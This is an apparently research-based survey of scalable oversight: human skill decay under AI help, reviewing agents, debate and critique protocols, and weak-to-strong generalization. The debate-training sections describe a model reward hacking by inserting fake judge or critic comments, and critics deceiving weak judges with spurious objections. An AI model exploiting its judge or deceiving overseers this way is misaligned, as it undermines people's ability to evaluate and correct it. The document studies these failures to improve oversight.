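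Fan considers it likely but unproven that the outcome depends on whether the person or the AI does the thinking. Researchers have randomly assigned the kind of help people get, but not how much thinking they do with it. People who ask for explanations may already be stronger or more motivated learners.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice site for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not observe AI use directly and so looked for signs of it, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and less frequent rapid debugging. Ordinary users who showed more of these signs improved slightly less, by about 6% of the average gain. Among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI, the difference was not significant. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds filter out people who use AI instead of practising, leaving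 those who use it to practise.

The professional Go players who improved after superhuman programs appeared had a similar safeguard, because they still had to choose their own moves in tournaments. People who supervise AI at work are seldom tested without AI's help.

### Whether the losses can compound

Taken at face value, the Polish result means that a doctor's odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.69 times their earlier level, a loss of about 65 Elo points (400 × log₁₀ 0.69 ≈ −64.5). AI agents gained roughly 575 points against professionals on freelance projects in thirteen months. The comparison is crude because the tasks are very different, but a single loss of this size would add little to the gap that AI progress is opening.

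Compounding requires that better AI lead people to practise less, and there is some evidence that it does. Yao cites a study in which recruiters given a high-quality AI tool disengaged, deferred to it and stopped improving. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. AI that gets both better and cheaper could therefore displace more practice each year. This effect has a limit, because practice can't fall any further once someone has stopped altogether.

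A skill shortage takes longer to become visible when people never acquire the skills than when their skills fade. Suppose a company has 100 reviewers who learned their work without AI, 10% of the remaining ones leave each year, and their replacements have always used AI. After five years 59 of the original reviewers are left, and after ten years 35. The company would notice little in the early years, because the remaining experts could handle the difficult cases. The newcomers also lack two advantages of an expert whose skill has faded, who can recover some of it through practice and remembers what good work looks like.

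A three-month experiment with patent lawyers, which Yao summarises, suggests that this replacement might go better for some people than for others. Senior lawyers who had worked with AI did better than a control group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but their scores were more often either good or poor. AI seems to have sped up learning for some of them and replaced it for others. Using AI at work also doesn't always leave people dependent on it. When an AI assistant at a call centre failed, workers who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced.

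### Overseeing agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can review them, and repeatedly requires approval. The person gradually loses situation awareness, or track of what the system is doing and what state it is in. They also do less of the work themselves, so they get less practice. Fluent explanations and long runs without trouble build trust, and experienced developers start to assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes the tests.

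The argument also includes a feedback loop that could compound. If developers train an agent on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, training favours confident, oversimplified summaries. Those summaries worsen the next reviewer's judgement, and developers then train the agent on that reviewer's approvals too.

Mitchell and colleagues support this with research on older automation and chatbots and with developers' accounts of their own work. None of the trials above spent months following people who supervise agents, so the size of the effect is unknown. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as it works.

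Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies for agents but do not test them. Some add deliberate friction, such as making reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, though the paper cites early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. Other remedies include training, enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. In 1983, Bainbridge similarly proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator.

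The closest tests come from other settings. In the mathematics trial, giving hints instead of answers prevented most or all of the harm, and feedback after an attempt helped people learn empathy. The evidence from colonoscopy on whether unaided practice protects skills is mixed. Doctors in both Poland and Japan kept doing about half of their examinations without AI, but only the Polish doctors' results got worse.

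How much practice overseers need also depends on what they have to do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes taking over when a system fails from detecting its errors. Someone who may have to take over must still be able to do the task at short notice. Someone who only has to spot errors and stop the system may need less practice, if the errors are visible and stopping is safe. Gaube and colleagues argue that in either case organisations must explicitly assign people to oversight and train them for it.

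Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. Reviewers who miss errors could be given a break, a different task or more training. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would then stop trusting it. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted might reduce this loss of trust, and would give them feedback they rarely get from ordinary oversight. But it would train them only on the kinds of error someone had thought to plant.

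## Debate and critique: helping a weaker judge assess a stronger model

Overseers whose skills are falling behind an AI's can get help from the AI. But the AI may be wrong, or may have learned to please, and an overseer who can't do the task can't tell directly. Researchers have three main procedures for getting usable help from a model that nobody fully trusts. In each, a weaker person or model acts as the judge and decides whether a stronger model's answer is right.

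In consultancy, one model argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. This resembles ordinary chatbot use. Researchers mostly use it as a baseline, because no other model argues against a persuasive case for a wrong answer. In critique, a second model, the critic, looks for faults in the answer. This helps when a fault is easier to confirm than to find. A programmer might need a day to find a bug in 2,000 lines of code, but only a minute to confirm that a particular input crashes the program.

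In debate, two models compete to persuade a judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train models. The method assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, honesty is the winning strategy, and the judge only has to follow the dispute until it narrows to a point small enough to check.

### How little a judge might have to read

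Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how small that point can be. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict. If a computation with *S* elementary steps can answer the question, the number is at most

log₂ S + 3.

Suppose the computation has a million steps, each of which combines two earlier bits into one. The first debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step. Her opponent, Bob, either accepts them all or names one step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that step, which takes 20 bits because 2²⁰ is about a million, plus its two inputs and its result, for a total of 23 bits. Bob has no mistake to name if all of Alice's steps are right, but if her final answer is wrong,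 at least one step must be wrong, and he can name it.

For a billion steps, the judge would have to read 33 bits, and each further tenfold increase would add only 3.3. If the number of steps in AI agents' work grew tenfold a year, as their time horizons recently have, the judge would have to read three or four more bits each year. Even a very large and growing gap in ability would then add little to the overseer's work.

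Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the judge can read this little on every question that debate can settle efficiently, including problems that would take far too long to solve directly. They also prove that the judge can't read much less. If the answer depends on every bit of a question *n* bits long, the judge must read at least about log₂ *n* bits. In their example, however complex the problem, a million-bit question needs only around 20 bits, which is close to the minimum. If the computation takes *n*² steps, the formula gives 43 bits, which is still very few.

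The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, questions with definite answers, and a judge who applies a rule to each step without error. Few research plans or business decisions break down into such steps. Counting bits also doesn't measure how long judging takes, since a single disputed point about an experiment's design could take a specialist a day. The paper lists as open problems what happens when debaters have limited computing power, what happens when the judge must supply human values, and whether debates between real language models scale this way.

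Limited debaters bring a particular danger, known as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater might present a thousand plausible steps with a flaw that neither side can find. The honest debater suspects the conclusion but can't say where the argument fails, and a judge who sees no error accepts it. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a remedy. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is. It can give each of the thousand steps a 99.9% chance of being right and still doubt the conclusion, because

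0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

To win, the prover must show that some estimate is clearly wrong, so hiding a flaw no longer helps the dishonest side. But a sound argument of a thousand steps would look just as doubtful to the estimator as one with a hidden flaw. The method therefore has to assume that true claims have arguments that hold up despite small errors in the estimates.

### What the early experiments could show

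To test any of these procedures, researchers need to know the right answers while the judge doesn't. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra suggested choosing tasks at which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts, a design known as sandwiching. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then grade the result.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version of this design, with known answers in place of experts. People answered specialised exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to consult, while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. Participants scored about ten percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without it. The results come from only four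 people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group who had outperformed the model unaided, because the design requires non-experts.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models of several sizes to summarise texts and criticise the summaries. People found about 50% more flaws when they read a model's criticisms. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they were also better critics, and on most tasks they were better overall at criticising their own work. The overseer's tools therefore improved along with the system. However, the models could often recognise a flawed answer but not say what was wrong with it, and the researchers found no clear sign that this shortfall shrank with size.

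Results for debate itself were mixed. In a 2022 study, short debates didn't help people answer reading comprehension questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debates between skilled people helped judges but debates between copies of GPT-4 didn't. Khan and colleagues (2024) got good results from debates between models. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy but often did little better than letting the judge answer directly.

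Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point to a likely reason in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In the successful studies, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. A debater who quotes the decisive passage gives the judge missing evidence, and debate helps less when the judge has the text too. Those experiments show that debate can bring out hidden facts, but an overseer of a more capable AI may have all the facts and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

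### People who start out wrong

In the largest recent test with people, neither side had a secret text. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people and wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One pair was about American policy towards supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Each person chose a statement and rated their confidence. In the debate condition, they then read two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 arguing opposite sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed.

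| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |

The improvement from debate is real but easy to overrate. With two statements to choose from, a group at 41% would rise to about 50% if the debate only made everyone unsure enough to guess. Only the last 7.6 points require people to recognise the better argument. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more errors to correct. The percentages imply about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With so few people, the nine-point difference in final scores could be chance.

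The votes are stronger evidence, since 65% is further from guessing, but Carro and colleagues calculated them from answers they had already collected, so the result should be confirmed in a new experiment. Judgments made with high confidence after the debate were also more accurate. Of all judgments by people who had read a debate on the question they answered, 61% were correct, compared with 74% of those with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. An overseer could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else. Group discussion after the debate did not change accuracy.

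The paper says that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the data are too weak to establish this. The rise to 58.4% was not statistically significant. People who answered a related question scored almost the same as people who answered the question they had read about, but the uncertainty on that difference runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, which is consistent with both no transfer and complete transfer.

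Model judges varied in how they responded to debate. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (a change that could be chance), and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers told the judges to start from a given belief, which was false in half the cases, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 7 and 10 points, while the other judges hardly changed or did worse. The summary "Weaker AI models do not" is therefore too broad, though nobody could have predicted from a model's general ability whether debate would help it.

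### When a critic helps a model judge

Elasky and colleagues looked for something that does predict it. A stronger model, the proposer, solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles. Another copy of that model, the critic, could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker judge saw the problem and the solution, then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. Unlike in most earlier studies, no model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

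The researchers scored judges by macro-F1. For correct solutions, F1 combines the share of the judge's approvals that were correct with the share of correct solutions that the judge approved. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for incorrect solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores poorly. If 60% of solutions are correct, such a judge is right 60% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 37.5%.

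| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Correct verdicts the judge had checked, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

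Debate helped the first three pairings and made no significant difference to the other two. In the first three, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge worked through the criticism for itself. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. General ability at the tasks did not explain the split. Models were better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so that did not explain it either.

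Most of the gain came from approving fewer wrong solutions. Judges in the successful pairings made this error 7 to 10 points less often and rejected correct solutions about as often as before. When the verdicts will serve as rewards, reducing wrong approvals is more valuable than reducing wrong rejections, because approving bad work trains a model to produce more of it.

A single criticism did as well as a full debate. When the researchers removed the later rebuttals, judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict as before in 94–99% of cases. The critic's opening contained its verdict and a concrete reason, such as an input that breaks the program. Once a judge has tried that input, further argument adds little evidence.

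The critic in these experiments also had no incentive to mislead, which may be why rebuttals made so little difference. Judges who saw the criticism scored within three points of the critic. They benefited from its better judgement but didn't improve on it, and would have scored about the same by simply trusting it. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how judges would do with a capable critic that tried to mislead them.

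Elasky and colleagues treat the condition as a hypothesis, and five pairings are too few to establish it. A measure unrelated to the outcome would still rank the three successes highest one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick three pairings out of five. The researchers also considered several measures, which makes a chance match more likely. The two halves of the condition failed together, so we can't tell which matters more. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones, which could itself explain their success. The size of the effect is uncertain too, since a simpler prompt for the judge cut the gain in the first row to 7.3 points.

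It is still useful, because anyone planning to rely on a critic can first use cases with known answers to test whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The two studies asked different questions, although their titles look contradictory. Carro and colleagues compared judges' opinions with the ones they had held earlier, and one of the two debaters always had to defend a falsehood. Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, and their critic gave its own assessment. The material also differed in how well a judge could check it. A judge can work through a program or a puzzle, but can only weigh the plausibility of a claim about aviation policy.

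The condition on critic and judge fits some of the first study's results. Most of the commercial models already answered 85% or more of the questions correctly, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy but plenty of room to improve people's. Gemma's accuracy looks as though it collapsed because the model could not check what it read. But nobody measured how often these judges checked anything, and Elasky and colleagues warn that their condition does not apply straightforwardly to debates with assigned sides.

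Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest instead that debate works best when the gap between debater and judge is neither too small nor too large. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to Opus 4.5 to benefit, and the small open models too far behind to follow the arguments. Human judges don't fit this pattern well, because they were presumably furthest behind on these topics and still improved. The study did not vary the gap directly.

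Both accounts imply that a wider gap has two opposing effects on the overseer. A more knowledgeable critic can contribute more, so AI progress can raise the overseer's ability for a while. At some point the judge can no longer check the critic's contributions, and the benefit stops or reverses. The results from human participants in the first study show that this point depends on more than the judge's knowledge of the subject.

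### Judges under pressure

The debaters so far were ordinary models following instructions. Training a model on the judge's decisions is a harder test of the judge, because the model tries many answers and learns whatever the judge rewards. If the judge makes predictable mistakes, the model learns to exploit them, which researchers call reward hacking.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The only reward came from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress. In one arrangement, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, a second copy of the model in training criticised each solution first, and was rewarded whenever the judge rejected the solution.

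With no critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert comments that posed as the judge's or the critic's own. By 30% of the way through training about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and grew more superficial. With a critic, accuracy levelled off at a slightly higher peak and stayed there. The peaks were 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one, and a model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered

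(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the performance gap. Two points is a small gain. The stability is worth more, because in real use nobody has the correct answers and so nobody can tell when to stop training.

Earlier in the year, Wells and colleagues had trained debaters in a similar way, with worse results. Kenton and colleagues report that the solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to deceive the judge with spurious objections, and the judge got worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. They stress that the model in that study had nearly mastered its problems before training began, whereas their own model still had much to learn.

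The two results are more similar than they seem. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic also came to win almost every time, by writing longer and longer objections that fooled the judge. Debate worked only after the researchers limited criticisms to between 50 and 150 words. They believe that debate training leads players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. A word limit is a crude restraint, since it may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

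Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post with the same title, argue that the critic's behaviour matters little as long as the model learns to give answers that survive the critic's attacks. Developers keep only the model's first answer after training, so the critic can act like a defence lawyer, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. This is a good argument for debate as a training method, but it doesn't help an overseer who has to read a criticism and decide whether to let an agent act.

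One experiment tested what happens when the judge falls further behind the model. The researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its reply to 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. The model exploited this weaker judge sooner. Letting the model answer the critique brought accuracy nearly back to the level the normal judge had reached with one critique. This extra help from the stronger model made up for much of the judge's weakness, though the experiment tested only one reduction in ability on one kind of task. The extra round had made no difference with the normal judge, which agrees with the finding that a single critique is enough for a judge that checks.

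The judge's ability still limited what the critic could achieve. In another test, the researchers used the known answers to reward a critic for persuading the judge of the truth. The critic could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but it was slow to learn to convince the judge.

It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions and criticisms for 28 questions and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. On programming tasks, selecting solutions by a weak judge's verdict alone made them less accurate, and adding a critic prevented this. Selecting the strongest criticisms as well brought no measurable benefit. Kenton and colleagues, however, found in preliminary runs that a critic not trained alongside the model was no better than no critic. Choosing the best of 10 or 20 attempts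 is much milder than training, so an untrained critic may be adequate only until the model learns to beat it, and Arcadia Alignment raises a similar possibility. In its experiments, rebuttals helped with programming and puzzles but did harm on formal proofs.

### When the helpers make the same mistakes

Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current AI systems to judge the training of the next generation, while people design the rules and audit the results. This arrangement depends heavily on whether the judge, the critic and the model under test fail in different cases.

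Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models both get a question wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if both are accurate overall or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that mistakes grow more similar as models become more capable, after allowing for their higher accuracy. The link with developers is less consistent. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. Their errors on the same questions correlated at about 0.65 after the influence of extreme values was limited, and errors were not detectably more alike among models from the same family.

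High correlations make second opinions much less valuable. Suppose *n* advisers make errors of the same typical size and each pair of advisers has a correlation of ρ. Averaging their answers leaves this fraction of one adviser's error variance:

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, averaging three models would leave 85% of a single model's variance, and averaging a hundred would leave 77%. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At 0.2, averaging three people's forecasts would leave 47% of a single person's variance.

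Forecasting probably exaggerates the problem. When something surprising happens, all well-informed forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they worked independently. Two perfect forecasters would have a correlation of 1. Some of the 0.77 correlation therefore comes from the unpredictability of events and would not carry over to checking a proof or a program.

If models' errors do converge as they improve, however, that convergence is one way the capability gap could compound. The overseer's share of each AI advance (*s* in the first section) would fall because the AI helper would increasingly miss the supervised system's mistakes. The two would also disagree less often, so the overseer would have fewer warnings.

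A model can be a useful critic of its own work. In the training experiment, the critic shared all its weights with the model that wrote the solutions, yet it kept the judge from deteriorating. In the five pairings, models that solved 60–74% of problems judged 76–91% of solutions correctly. Guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no verdicts right, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. But models evidently catch some of their own errors when their task is to look for them, and the errors that remain are those they make both when solving a problem and when checking the solution.

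Panels of different models may judge debates better than panels of copies. Carro and colleagues let panels of seven model judges discuss a debate they had read. When the panel mixed models from several developers, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. In these uniform panels, judges in the minority gave up a correct view more often than a wrong one (16.5% against 8.6%), so agreement was not evidence that the panel was right. The mixed judges also had different invented personalities, which could explain some of the benefit.

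People also make different mistakes from AI models, as the mixed groups in medical diagnosis showed. In the debate study, though, people who discussed their verdict with two AI models improved their accuracy only from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers had assigned one model to each side, so the discussion was more like another debate than independent advice.

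## Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

Debate and critique make a judge's verdicts more accurate, but developers will still have to train models on some wrong verdicts. A strong model might work out from flawed verdicts what the judge was trying to assess, and then do the task better than the judge could. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023).

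The experiments used a small model in place of the human supervisor. The researchers trained it on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels alone. They also trained the larger model on correct answers to measure how well it could perform. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student outperforms its supervisor.

Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels could work if the strong model already has the relevant knowledge. A model that can write complicated code probably also represents internally whether the code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to show the model which question to answer.

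### The share of the gap a student recovers

Burns and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (student's best score − supervisor's score).

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student trained on its labels scores 72%, and the same student trained on correct answers scores 80%. The student has recovered 12 of the 20 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 60%. The other 8 points are ability that training on the weak labels did not bring out.

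If people used such a student to check another model's work, PGR would play much the same role as *s*, the overseer's gain for each point the AI gains. Suppose a stronger student could reach 90%, while the supervisor and PGR both stay at 60%. The student then scores 78%, a gain of 6 points out of a possible 10, and the shortfall grows from 8 points to 12. The shortfall therefore widens even when PGR is constant, and it widens faster and faster if PGR falls as the gap grows.

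### What happened as the gap widened

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and their training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. One of the three kinds of task was reward modelling, predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

| Task | PGR with plain training | As the student grew |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 20% even across very wide gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | Rose |
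| Chess puzzles | Above 40% for some small gaps, near zero for the weakest supervisors | Fell |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Stayed low |

On chess puzzles, larger students eventually stopped scoring higher. They kept improving on the language tasks, but the abilities those tasks require may have been unusually easy to elicit. The largest models could do many of the tasks after seeing a few examples in the prompt, and had probably met similar questions in training. Students recovered little of the performance gap on reward modelling, which is the most worrying of the three results because that task is closest to how companies train their models.

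In a smaller experiment, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy labelled photographs to train two stronger models that had never trained on labelled images. The weaker of the two reached 60.7% accuracy, compared with 63.7% when trained on correct labels. The stronger one reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9%. Although the stronger model was more accurate, it fell almost 11 points short of its accuracy with correct labels, while the other fell 3 points short. It also had a lower PGR, the share of the gap between the classifier's accuracy and the model's accuracy with correct labels that was recovered (42%, compared with 58%).

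Results on newer models are also mixed. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained students from two open model families on general-knowledge questions. The teacher in each family was the model with the fewest parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. It scored 43.1% in the OLMo2 family and 52.6% in Qwen3.

| Teacher → student | Student before training | After the teacher's labels | After filtered labels | After correct answers |
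|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 1 → 7 | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| OLMo2, 1 → 13 | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 → 4 | 72.0% | 78.5% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 → 14 | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

The largest OLMo2 student recovered 83% of the gap by the formula above, but it would have scored 81% without any training because it already far outperformed its teacher. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore count only improvement over the untrained student. Training on the teacher's labels gave the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 student 48% of the improvement that training on correct answers would have given, and the 13-billion-parameter student only 12%. For the Qwen3 students in the table, the figure rose with size, from 76% for the smaller to 87% for the larger.

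### What better training methods did

Burns and colleagues got their best results by changing the training objective to reward the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. On language tasks with the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80%. Smaller students did slightly worse with this method than with plain training.

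They also tried crossing a wide gap in several small steps. The supervisor labelled data for a slightly larger model, which then labelled data for a larger one still, and so on. This bootstrapping helped on chess puzzles, where small gaps had been much easier to cross than large ones. It helped little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Reward modelling did improve, by 10 to 20 points of PGR, when they first trained the student on the text of the conversations without showing it which answers people preferred, but no method they tried worked in every setting.

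To produce the filtered labels in the table, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to estimate from the teacher's internal activity whether each label was right, then kept only the labels it rated highest. Students trained on these labels scored close to those trained on correct answers. On chess puzzles, the filter also worked well with bootstrapping. The largest student solved 48.2% of test puzzles after a chain of small steps, compared with 44.1% after one big step.

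That student beat even a student trained on correct answers, which solved 40%. The advantage came mostly from the filter, which had selected more useful training puzzles. When the researchers kept the puzzles chosen for the single big step but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the score hardly changed.

The filter itself must be trained on questions with known answers. It worked on new sets of questions in the same format but performed worse when the format changed. An overseer would therefore need trustworthy answers to some similar questions, presumably easier ones, and would not know whether the filter still worked on the hard ones.

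### When a student outgrows its teacher's errors

Suppose 30% of a teacher's yes-or-no labels are wrong. If the errors are random, no rule fits new labels better than the correct rule, which matches 70% of them, so a student with enough data should find it. If the teacher is instead wrong on exactly the longest 30% of questions, the rule "give the right answer, except on long questions" matches every label, and training favours it over the correct rule.

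In a test on science questions, Burns and colleagues found that the student hardly improved on the supervisor when it could easily reproduce the supervisor's errors. The student did much better when they replaced those errors with the same number of random ones.

Theorists have tried to predict the improvement from how much the student disagrees with its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses a result of this form:

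student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε).

The misfit is the difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels. If the teacher's error is 0.30, the misfit is 0.12 and the remainder ε is 0.02, then the student's error is at most 0.20. A developer can measure the misfit without knowing any correct answers, but cannot measure the remainder that way. The remainder is small only under conditions that are hard to check.

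Improving the teacher can reduce the student's error more than proportionally. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that in one simplified kind of network, the student's error can shrink roughly as the square of the teacher's. Ignoring constants, a teacher error of 0.1 would give a student error of 0.01, a tenth as large, while a teacher error of 0.5 would give 0.25, half as large. The paper also identifies conditions under which the student doesn't improve on the teacher.

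More labels from a weak supervisor do not always produce a better student. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) proves, for a simple linear model, that the student beats its teacher only when the number of labels is within a certain range. The student learns too little if it has fewer labels than that, and extra labels make it inherit the teacher's noise. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) finds that with plenty of data, a student can correct the teacher's labels early in training and then get worse.

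Large language models did the same in OpenAI's experiments. When the gap between student and supervisor was wide, the student's accuracy at reward modelling often rose and then fell before the student had seen every example once. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 points to PGR on reward modelling and 15 on language tasks. Finding that moment requires correct answers, so an overseer would have the same difficulty as in the debate training experiment.

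In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of partly trained versions of open models. They found that students began to outperform their supervisors only after a certain amount of pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. In their theory, the improvement then levels off at a point set by the supervisor's bias.

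Systematic errors can remain even with unlimited labels. Suppose a teacher model learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which nearly every cow stands in a pasture, then labels photographs for a stronger student in which many cows stand in deserts. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, show that the student's advantage over the teacher tends to shrink, and can disappear, as the share of unusual cases, such as cows in deserts, differs more between the teacher's training data and the data it labels. Retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident helped. Human overseers may well face the same mismatch, because they learned their judgement on familiar cases and a more capable AI will bring them unfamiliar ones.

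A teacher is most useful if it knows things the student doesn't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* gives the example of a student with 60% accuracy that learns from a teacher with 70% and reaches 75%. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate supervisor isn't necessarily the best one. People should have an advantage as supervisors, since their mistakes differ from AI models' mistakes. But models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so human mistakes may be the easiest for them to reproduce.

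### Learning to imitate the supervisor

The main objection to this approach is that a model trained on human labels could learn to predict what a person would say instead of giving its own best answer. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments may understate this danger, because their strong models had never trained on text from the weak supervisors.

Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and fewer still when they were rewarded for confidence. This is encouraging, but it may only mean that small models' errors are hard for large models to learn. The test on science questions suggests that the advantage largely disappears when the errors are easy to learn, although some early results suggest that rewarding confidence can help even then.

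An overseer might also be able to see signs of imitation. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with scarce data or unreliable rewards. Models that reached their maximum training reward quickly tended to have memorised answers, and their written reasoning didn't justify their answers.

A more radical approach is to drop the supervisor's labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model search for labels that didn't contradict one another and that it could predict each from the others. People guessed the gender of blog authors correctly 60% of the time, while this method reached 80%, as high as training on correct answers. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained with the method did about as well overall as one trained on Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and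 safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

The method can only find concepts that already stand out to the model. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance. In oversight, the model's concept of "safe" could therefore replace the overseer's.

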